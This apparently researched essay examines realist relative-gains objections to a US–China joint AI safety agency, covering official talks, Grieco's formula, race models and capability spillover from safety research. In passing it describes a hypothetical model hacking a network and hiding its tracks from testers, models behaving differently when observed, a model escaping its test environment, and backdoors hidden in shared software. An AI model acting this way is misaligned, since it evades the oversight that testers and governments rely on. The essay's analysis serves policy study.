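# Relative-gains concerns about sharing AI safety information with China in a joint agency

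## What a joint AI safety agency would share and where US–China contacts stand

A joint AI safety agency is a proposed international body in which the United States and China would share what they learn about the dangers of advanced AI. None exists as of December 2026. The case for one is that harm from AI could cross borders. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, points out that people could misuse a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause a catastrophe anywhere. The case against comes mostly from realists, who see international politics as a contest among states that cannot count on anyone else for protection. They worry about relative gains, meaning how much more or less a state gets from cooperation than its rival does. Information that makes both countries safer could still help China more than it helps the United States, or help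 China build stronger AI.

Suppose an American laboratory finds that an unreleased model, given the right software tools, can break into a copy of a bank's network and then hide its tracks from the testers. The joint agency, which has Chinese staff, asks for the details. The laboratory could send a two-line warning, add the test scores, or send the whole file, including the instructions that produced the behaviour, the log of what the model did and the change in training that stopped it. A Chinese engineer who wants to protect a Chinese model would much prefer the whole file, but would also learn from it how well the American model hacks, how to get that performance from a model, and perhaps something about how the laboratory trains its models.

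Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, has already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the company's new model, Claude Mythos. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos had found unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model to the public. Instead it set up Project Glasswing to help selected organisations harden their systems. By July the project had 150 members in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). A joint agency would normally ask for less than the think tank did, since it would want information about a model rather than use of it, and the dispute is over how much information is safe to share.

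### Three flows of information

Safety research, evaluation results and incident reports would all pass through a joint agency, but they come from different people and carry different risks.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose that the US and Chinese governments share safety research on alignment (getting a model to do what its users intend), on controls that keep a model inside a safe environment, and on ways to close the entry points attackers use. AI companies, universities and government institutes in each country would share their work with their counterparts in the other. Researchers already publish much of this work, so an agency would matter most for what companies keep private.

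An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might check whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently when it appears to be being observed. The results matter most for frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, because nobody has had long to learn what they can do. The company that built the model, or a government institute that tested it, would send the results to the agency's technical staff, who would pass them to testers in the other country.

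Singer compares AI evaluations to the crash tests done on cars before sale, but notes two differences. AI tests are new and mostly unstandardised, and a model changes after release as developers update it and users discover new abilities. Evaluation results therefore go out of date, unlike crash ratings, so an exchange of results would have to be continuous to be very useful.

Even people who favour an exchange disagree about its limits. Singer would let the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He would not let them explain how they prompt models into disclosing sensitive data, or share the specialised knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology. MacCarthy and Schonander would allow more. They want each side to feel free to share its approaches and tools, but only for dealing with cyberattacks, reliability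 failures that could wreck critical infrastructure, and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

Incident reports are notices that something has gone wrong or is about to. For example, a model might have escaped its test environment, thieves might have copied one, or someone might be using one to attack a power grid. The company would tell its own government, which would tell either the agency or the other government directly. Whichever received the report would then warn the people running the systems at risk. Speed matters more for these reports than for research or test results, because a warning that takes a week to draft may be useless.

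The information an agency needs to request also depends on whether a model has open weights, meaning that the developer has published its parameters for anyone to download and run. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, nearly all of China's models are open. Users can alter an open model without the developer's knowledge, which makes the original safeguards hard to maintain. But an American tester can run an open Chinese model to see how it behaves, while a Chinese tester studying a closed American model depends much more on what the company chooses to disclose.

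Proposals for such an agency usually borrow from two existing bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes nuclear safety standards, relays accident reports, and sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets air safety standards, audits how well states apply them, and specifies how states should investigate crashes and report their findings. An AI agency modeled on either body would agree on common tests, collect results and incident reports from its members, send out warnings, and, if it followed the IAEA closely, carry out inspections.

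MacCarthy and Schonander want something much looser, a network of specialist officials with no regulatory power. Part of that already exists in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which launched in November 2024 and shares research and testing practice among member governments that do not include China.

### Official talks since 2024

The first US–China government meeting on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly and produced no agreement. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Singer writes that the Americans wanted a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks, while the Chinese side wanted the United States to lift its export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the subject as military AI, but they also say the discussion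 turned to politics and trade.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest joint position from the Biden years, and it required no exchange of information. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that it was not a formal agreement and that neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's. The two governments negotiated when and where to state the policy, but each had its own reasons for it.

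Contacts resumed under President Donald Trump, who made a state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first by an American president in nine years. A Chinese academic analysis (Fudan University, 2026) credits the visit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. The visit produced few concrete results. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, but China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that neither side signed anything.

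Over the summer, American analysts disagreed about what such a dialogue should achieve. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hoped for a crisis mechanism with red lines on issues such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander, who report both views, thought both too ambitious. They favour what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls parallel action, in which each side describes what it does about a risk without making its own precautions depend on a concession from the other. That would spare the two governments from bargaining over who gains more, though the descriptions themselves might still reveal something useful to the other side.

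The first US–China AI dialogue of the Trump period took place in September 2026, during a round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry called it the first under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, which distinguishes it from the earlier Geneva talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The setting is a little awkward because Singer and McGuire both want export controls kept out of safety talks, and here trade negotiators were hosting them. The expected agenda had included intellectual property protection and the risks of frontier models since July, according to Asia Times (2026). During the same weekend of meetings, Bessent proposed that the two governments warn each other of dangerous AI incidents, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026).

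Xi then came to Washington for a two-day summit, which closed without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet with two commitments: a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a communication channel for AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which differ only slightly. The next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. The White House also calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the State Council calls it "AI".

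These are the firmest commitments so far, because both governments put them in writing, but they contain almost no detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Neither text requires anyone to share test results or research findings.

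Bessent went further in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was only one side's expectation, but such an exchange would begin the second of the flows above, evaluation, by sharing methods though not results. The same report says Trump had been reluctant at the September summit to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, a reason close to the realist objection. The November talks were still due a week after the speech, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

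Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, for about an hour, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, Washington had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The next day, Bessent described a more specific understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not launch major military actions on its own. His account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no new session of the AI dialogue.

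Both descriptions of Shenzhen came from American officials in television interviews, so they deserve less weight than the paired September texts. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. Like the 2024 nuclear statement, the understanding concerns what each country does with its own systems, and it could hold without either country learning anything about the other's models.

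A fourth meeting should follow at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne lists tariffs and a trade truce as the topics for that meeting. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two leaders may still discuss AI, but the G20 itself looks less likely to, since Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington was hollowing out the summit's wider agenda.

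### How far ahead the United States is

The realist objection is strongest for whichever country leads, because the leader has more to reveal. In December 2026 the United States leads. The strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese ones trail by some months. Officials tend to assert the lead without measuring it. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, but he gave no figure for the lead. He said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry, which does not measure the gap between models. Singer, writing in May, expected Chinese models to match Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon.

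Comparisons of public models can also understate the American position, because companies and the government hold some systems back. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release in April. After an export control order in June, Washington was still limiting the model's successor, Mythos 5, to approved American users in July.

The American lead over China is a matter of months, which supports arguments both for and against sharing. If a shared file saved Chinese developers eight weeks, it would erase a good part of that lead. But most of the file's contents would be out of date, or known in China anyway, within the year.

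## Why a gain for both sides can still be refused

An exchange of safety information that made both countries safer would give each an absolute gain, meaning what a state gets from cooperation regardless of what others get. Kenneth Waltz explained why a state might still refuse such an exchange in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the book on which most modern versions of the argument are based. No authority stands above states, a condition called anarchy, so a partner that grows stronger through a deal may later use that strength to threaten the other. An insecure state will therefore ask which side gains more, and may turn down a real benefit to stop a rival from getting a bigger one.

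Joseph Grieco (1988) made this argument in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* against liberal institutionalists, who accept that anarchy makes cooperation hard but think international institutions can help states cooperate. They treated cheating as the main obstacle. Grieco replied that they had misread the realists, who hold that a state also has to worry about a partner that keeps every promise but gains more than it does.

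An AI agency could face both cheating and unequal gains. If China took American incident reports and sent none of its own, that would be cheating, and a rule of strict exchange might stop it. But even if China sent every file it promised, the American files might be worth more because they describe more advanced models, and inspections would not change that difference.

### Grieco's formula

Grieco expressed the worry as a formula for what a deal is worth to a state:

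U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is the rival's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to a gap between the two. The state accepts if U, its overall utility, is above zero. Grieco assumed that k is always positive, but expected it to be higher between old adversaries than between allies, on security than on trade, for a state whose power is declining, and where a gain is easy to turn into strength in other fields. Most of these conditions point to a high k for the United States when it deals with China over AI.

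The table shows an exchange worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| What the exchange does | US gain (V) | China's gain (W) | k | U | US decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves information only | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | Accept |
| Moves information only | 3 | 5 | 2 | −1 | Refuse |
| Also spares each side a loss of 4 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 3 | Accept |
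| Also spares the US a loss of 4 and China a loss of 6 | 7 | 11 | 2 | −1 | Refuse |

The first two rows differ only in k, how much the United States minds being outgained, and that difference reverses its decision. The break-even point is k = 1.5. In the third row, the exchange also helps prevent a disaster in which each side would have lost 4. The gap is still 2, but the American gain is now large enough to outweigh it. At k = 2, avoiding a loss of anything over 1 for each side would be enough. Avoiding an equal loss raises U by the size of that loss without changing the gap, so for any fixed k, the exchange is worthwhile to the United States if it helps avert a large enough common danger.

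This is the best short answer to the realist objection, but it assumes a good deal. The saving of 4 has to be an expected value. If each country would lose 40 in a disaster, the exchange must make one ten percentage points less likely, and nobody knows how to estimate that reduction for an AI agency. The danger also has to threaten both countries about equally. In the last row China has more to lose, so preventing the disaster widens the gap and the United States refuses again. Under the formula, Washington would accept a higher risk to itself because Beijing's risk was higher still, which is a strange result.

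W should count only what China gains because of the exchange. If Chinese developers would have worked out the same fix two months later, W is the value of using it for those two months. The comparison also assumes that refusing has a value of zero because the two countries would carry on as before. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, gives a reason to doubt this. In his model, states unsure of each other's territorial aims arm to deter attack. This military spending makes the status quo less attractive to each state, which gives the other more to fear. The model is about territory rather than AI, but if refusal led both countries to race harder, its value would be below zero and some deals with a negative U would still be the better choice.

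The formula does not fit Grieco's own account very well either. He described states as defensive, worried about falling behind but not eager to widen a lead. Yet if China also has a k of 2, the formula gives the information-only exchange a value of 9 for China, with 5 from the gain itself and 4 from gaining more than the United States.

A high k also changes the kind of game the two countries are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Monitoring and the threat of retaliation can help because both sides want the cooperative outcome. At k = 2, the United States would rather have no exchange than the information-only exchange, even if China carried it out perfectly. Game theorists call this deadlock, and monitoring cannot resolve it.

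Some philosophers think even the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong picture of AI competition. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the view that each country should race to artificial general intelligence whatever the other does. They argue that racing increases several risks, that its advocates may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that one country's racing makes its opponent more likely to race. If they are right, a larger gain for China matters less, because the lead it threatens is worth less. But this requires realists to be wrong about the benefits of winning, which is much of what the two camps disagree about.

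### Snidal, Powell and Keohane

Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the effect of relative-gains concerns depends on how many states matter. When there are only two, one side's relative gain is the other's relative loss, but when there are more, a state that refuses a deal may fall behind others that accept one. Suppose the United States has a second rival, as important as China, that gets nothing from the information-only exchange at k = 2. The two rivals' average gain is then 2.5, which is less than the United States' own gain of 3. If the United States compares itself with that average, U rises from −1 to 4, and it accepts the exchange. Snidal concluded that relative gains seriously block cooperation only when there are two dominant states or a few very unequal ones.

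Frontier AI is close to that exception. Adding forty other governments to an agency would make it more representative, but it wouldn't add a third rival comparable to the United States and China. Snidal's reply applies better to companies. An American laboratory competes with other American laboratories as well as with Chinese ones, and might gain on all of them by getting safety information first. That gives the company a reason to take part, but governments will decide whether the agency exists.

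*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) traced the concern for relative gains to the constraints states face, rather than to their preferences, as most earlier work had. In Powell's model, a state cares only about its own gain, but a rival that gains more today may be able to attack it tomorrow. If the expected losses from fighting are low enough to make war a real option, the state has to consider the gap in gains, and cooperation collapses. The same state can ignore the gap and cooperate when those losses would be too high for war to be worthwhile. Grieco's k, the weight a state gives to relative gains, therefore depends on the state's situation and can fall when that situation changes.

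The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) praises Powell for showing how much of the debate was badly stated, and adds that any division of a good is relative. When India accepts the status quo in a dispute with China, China keeps what it has and India gets less than it wants, however much goodwill follows. Members of a joint AI agency would face similar bargaining over what information each side sends, and calling the result a mutual gain would not settle who sends what.

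Powell's condition holds only partly between the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, so neither could use a modest lead in AI to conquer the other without suffering unacceptable damage. But a country can use a better hacking model without going to war, and can use the threat of it as leverage in trade negotiations. AI might also weaken the nuclear deterrent itself. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, give the example of an automated system that finds another country's nuclear weapons, which might let the system's owner destroy them before they could be used. On Powell's reasoning, then, the agency should worry most about sharing anything that helps with cyberattacks or with tracking weapons, and much less about sharing, for example, ways to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm.

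The institutionalist Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions help states cooperate by making agreements easier to reach, giving members information about who is complying, and making a bad reputation more damaging. These functions all address cheating. He and Lisa Martin took up unequal gains in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995), arguing that an institution can also show members how the gains are divided and help even them out over time. An AI agency could record what each country sent and received, and one side could owe the other more reports in the next round. But it would be hard to value what they exchanged. A hundred Chinese test results on open models, which Americans can test themselves, might be worth less than one page from an American laboratory.

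Keohane's argument also depends on states expecting to deal with each other for a long time, so that future cooperation is worth more than the gain from a single betrayal. Anyone who thinks the first country to build a much more powerful AI will gain a lasting advantage has reason to give less weight to later cooperation. Realists in Washington who hold that view will find little reassurance in an arrangement where the two countries' gains even out over ten years.

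Grieco gave the realist answer in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). He said that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument without confronting it. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it ignored other important reasons why states are sensitive to gaps in gains. A rival can use an advantage to gain bargaining power as well as to threaten force, and a state that falls behind cannot be sure what its rival will want in twenty years. This is a fair point about AI, because nobody can say which abilities will matter for military power in five years. But an objection based on what might someday matter applies to nearly any exchange, including ones that governments accept, so it cannot settle how much weight the gap deserves in a particular case.

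### Knowing how close the rival is

The argument over relative gains assumes that sharing makes both countries safer. Some game-theory models of technology races give reasons to doubt this, and those reasons would apply even if both sides gained equally.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

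The model's surprising result is that knowledge of capabilities can make the race more dangerous. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak. But a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, which limits the risk of disaster. When both capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the other team is close behind. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.9 runs a 10% risk of disaster, and one ahead by 0.2 runs an 80% risk. In the second row of the table, the teams mind losing less, and precautions matter more, relative to capability, in deciding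 who wins. Under those conditions, a weak team that does not know its rival's capability is a bigger problem than a leader with a close rival, so public knowledge is safer.

Sharing evaluation results through an agency would move the United States and China toward the last column of the table. Sharing safety research would do so much less, since research on how to contain a model need not reveal how capable the model is. The zeros in the table are not a practical alternative, because companies now test their own models constantly and know a lot about what they can do. The move would also be smaller than the theoretical model implies, because each country can already measure the other's public models. Shared results would add most where companies have not released their systems.

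Armstrong and colleagues simplified their model by assuming that the team with the highest score always wins, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that the teams cannot make agreements. They also left out enmity above 1, where a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that some actors might risk everyone's death rather than lose. It adds that racing encourages secrecy, so the public might not hear about the risk until later.

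The assumption that the best team always wins matters a lot. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the basic set-up for two states but gave the weaker one a chance of winning by luck. That chance shrinks as m, which they call decisiveness, rises. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 55% of the time when m is 1 and about 98% when m is 20. When m is low, cutting corners does little to raise a state's chance of winning, so both states are more careful.

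In one model of a technology race, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In the main simulation, with enmity set at 0.9, this happens once decisiveness (m) passes about 6. Below that, openness reduces risk, because states compete less when they can see a wide gap between their capabilities. A state that doesn't know its rival's capabilities may also overestimate them, as the United States did in the missile race of the late 1950s, and take risks to close a gap that does not exist.

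Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that people who expect quick, predictable progress probably think m is high. They advise against believing the hype, citing a survey in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every job by 2060. AI has since improved much faster than that forecast implied, which makes a decisive race more plausible and strengthens the case for caution with capability scores.

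Two of the paper's extensions bear on the United States and China. In one, the losing state's tests can also cause a disaster, and both states spend less on safety because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This seems closer to AI than the basic version, since both countries test and release powerful models. The other extension assumes that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, which leads a democracy facing an autocracy to cut corners. The support for that assumption comes mainly from research on military casualties, which would be a weak basis for predicting how Chinese AI companies behave.

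The states in the model cannot choose what to disclose or agree to slow down in return for seeing each other's results, which is what an agency would exist to let them do. A newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarized in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), lets two firms choose how fast to advance while both face the risk of a shared disaster. The firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. Test scores could therefore help countries keep to an agreement to slow down, even though the same scores could start a race between countries without one.

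There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development, under three levels of maximum risk. Being behind pushed players toward the unsafe choice, which fits the idea of a reckless laggard better than that of a nervous leader. But the risk in the experiment fell on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both countries. People playing a game are also a poor guide to how a government or a laboratory would act with billions of dollars at stake.

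### When safer technology invites more risk

Sharing safety research raises a different problem, called risk compensation. People who feel safer often take more risks, as some drivers do when they wear seat belts. Competition makes the effect stronger, because a developer whose systems become safer can take more risks to get ahead.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states that progress through three levels of knowledge about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the most powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that hurts both sides. Once a state reaches the third level, it can deploy without any risk of disaster.

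In one of the paper's examples, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and one state starts ahead. If each use of the most powerful version of the technology carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, both states hold back from it. Between about 17% and 20%, they use it only if they are tied. Below 17%, they use it throughout the race. A discovery that cut the danger from 21% to 16% would make each use safer but raise the total risk of disaster, because the states would start using a version they had previously avoided. A discovery that cut the danger to almost nothing would lower the total risk.

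For that reason, Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety result until it is good enough to reduce the danger substantially. They do not treat this as a general rule, because when enmity is high, states may already be deploying the most powerful technology they have, and making it safer then simply reduces the risk. Greater hostility between the United States and China therefore makes a realist more worried about helping the rival, even though it also makes a safety improvement less likely to tempt either country into something it was not already doing.

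The model also implies that when enmity is high and the weaker state can still win with inferior technology, a close race is safer than one with a clear leader. The trailing state takes more risk because it has no better chance of winning. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, and would take less risk. If enmity is lower or the trailing state is weaker, a clear lead is safer. Where a close race is safer, sharing that helped Chinese laboratories catch up could reduce the danger to both countries while eliminating the United States' lead, a trade-off that Grieco's formula measures.

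These results come from a simplified game with only three levels of knowledge, in which each state can see the other's level and losing is always better than a disaster. The results also describe the safest way the states could play, so they are close to a best case. The examples are mostly weapons, which governments decide whether to deploy, whereas a commercial laboratory releasing a chatbot has other concerns, including customers, lawsuits and funding.

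Trager, Paolo Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe have a related model of how competition affects the safety gained from a breakthrough. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* gives the example of a method that makes AI systems safer with little loss of performance, which every company and government then learns. A few years later, their systems might be just as risky as before, because each developer has used the extra safety to build something more powerful. The outcome depends on how close developers already were to the highest performance they could reach. Those near that limit have little room to take more risk, so the breakthrough makes them safer. Cautious developers have more room, so a small improvement may do little to make them safer.

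The same model can produce a net increase in risk, but only if the safety improvement applies at every level of performance and the contest has a particular mathematical form. Modeling Cooperation calls that outcome highly unlikely in practice. Losing part of the benefit is the more realistic worry, and it can still affect the decision. In the worked example, at k = 2, the United States accepts only if the shared saving is more than 1. With a saving of 4, it would still accept if risk compensation removed half the value, but would refuse if it removed more than three quarters.

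*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that subsidizing a safety-conscious developer may not improve safety unless that developer is much more safety-conscious than its competitors.

In all of these models, the danger falls as enmity falls, but an agency could hardly promise to reduce enmity, though it might help. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, look for a bargain that rivals could keep even while hostile. The leading country shares some of its discoveries, and in return the lagging country stops pursuing the most dangerous technology. Money would work less well, because a country that took a single payment could go back to racing, and regular payments would stop once the leader was too far ahead to catch. Shared knowledge keeps the lagging country close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

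A realist would object that the bargain requires the leader to give away part of its lead. When being first brings a very large reward, the bargain also works only if that lead is neither too small nor too large. If the laggard is too far behind, the leader may see no need to trade knowledge for its restraint. The bargain can survive imperfect monitoring, but the model provides no way to measure a unit of AI knowledge. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date. That would go much further than anything the United States and China have discussed, and their written commitments of September 2026 do not bind either country to give up any line of AI development in return.

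## How safety research can improve capabilities, and ways to share it

Some methods for making AI models safer have also made them much more useful, so safety research may be harder for rivals to share than it seems. This effect, called capability spillover, is an improvement in what AI systems can do that results from work or information meant to make them safer. If spillover is large, an agency that shared safety research with China would also reduce the American lead in AI.

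### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers now use to train most chatbots. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for doing well. That works for a game with a score, but it is hard to write a formula that measures how well a system has tidied a table. A badly written formula is also a safety problem, because the system may earn a high reward by doing something its designers never wanted.

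Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with human judgement. A person watches two clips of the system at work, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, gives each clip a score r and learns to predict the person's choices from the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

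"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes a way to train an AI system by asking people which of two short clips of its behaviour they prefer. A model learns from these choices to score clips, so that a clip scoring one point higher should be preferred about 73% of the time. The system then trains to raise its predicted score, and people compare new clips as its behaviour changes. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. The paper says the work matters because AI systems might pursue goals that differ from ours, and because reinforcement learning could take on many more tasks. The second reason is a capability goal, so the later spillover from safety research to capabilities was not entirely an accident.

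*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model. Contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's own answers, and the team used these rankings to train a reward model. Finally, the team trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The result, InstructGPT, was safer in some respects. When the answer should have come only from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when prompted to be respectful, though it was no less biased.

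InstructGPT was also far more useful. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a reaction from the time, pointed out that this should interest even researchers who cared only about capabilities. A country short of advanced chips would place more value on getting better answers from a smaller model, so a similar discovery today could help China more than the United States. However, the contractors were judging answers to typical customer requests, and a small model whose answers people prefer does not have all the abilities of a large one.

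In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it also trained with RLHF. Paul Christiano argued soon afterwards, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He expected safety researchers to account for little of AI's progress, because there are few of them and they are not trying hard to speed it up. One commenter disagreed, guessing that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and that RLHF deserved most of the credit. A reply said the figure was possible, but estimated that powerful AI would have arrived only one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release.

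By then the basic method had been public for five years, and few laboratories had built anything similar. OpenAI also had a strong model to start from, a team of trained contractors and the software to run the method at scale. A rival might therefore learn less from a paper than from the data and engineering behind it.

### What a rival could do with other safety research

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. A rival could use it to look for hidden goals in its own models, which is the purpose of much of the research, or to design better models. A frequently cited example of better design is H3, a language-model design that drew on Anthropic's interpretability work and needs less computation than the standard design to handle long texts. A commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study* wrote that, as far as they knew, no such advance had yet reached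 the best models, but that a single one that did could have a very large effect.

Companies have since started to use interpretability in training. *Features as Rewards*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes small detectors, called probes, that read a model's internal activity for signs that a claim is false. Goodfire used the probes' readings as rewards and found that the model invented fewer facts without getting worse at other things. *Intentional design*, also from Goodfire, proposes a larger plan to steer what a model learns throughout its training. A chatbot that invents fewer facts is both safer and a better product, so a rival that learned these methods would benefit in both ways. The rival might also inherit a problem, because *Goodfire and training on interpretability* points out that training a model against a detector may eventually ruin the detector as a safety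 check.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that people should judge interpretability research by what it enables them to do as well as by how well it explains models. If researchers follow that advice, the overlap between safety and capabilities research is more likely to grow, and their results will be more useful to a rival too.

Oversight researchers look for ways to supervise models on work that people cannot easily check, for example by having one model criticise another's answers. Developers who train a model on hard mathematics or long programs also need a reliable way to tell good answers from bad. A rival could therefore use a strong oversight method to train more capable models, which makes oversight one of the riskier kinds of safety research to share.

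Safeguards against misuse include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what users send and receive, and removing dangerous knowledge from the model. They do little to make a model better at ordinary work. But a rival could study the details to get around the safeguards on American models, and a list of what a filter blocks shows what its designers consider dangerous. The benefit to China would also be limited, because most Chinese models have open weights, and a filter on a company's server has no effect on a copy of the model running on someone else's computer.

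Research on protecting a model's weights, which a thief could copy to obtain the model, does not make a rival's AI more capable. But a description of one laboratory's defences would help a thief get past them. Better security in China would also make Chinese models harder for American intelligence agencies to study, which Washington might count as a loss. However, both countries would gain if criminals found it harder to steal a dangerous Chinese model.

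### Four risks and four areas of cooperation

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks of joint safety research. Such research could advance the global frontier of AI capabilities, including harmful ones. It could improve a rival's strategic AI more than the leader's. It could expose sensitive information about other technology, for instance if a study of AI cyberattacks required details of a country's digital infrastructure. It could also give a hostile partner opportunities to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The relative-gains argument is about the second risk, but a government would have to consider all four.

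They consider these risks in four areas of work. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure is the hardware and software that researchers use. The work on evaluations covers methods for testing models, not the test results.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
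|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely if it only confirms known claims | Unlikely if both sides already know what they are checking | Inspectors may learn about chips and site security | A partner could build in a way to fake compliance |
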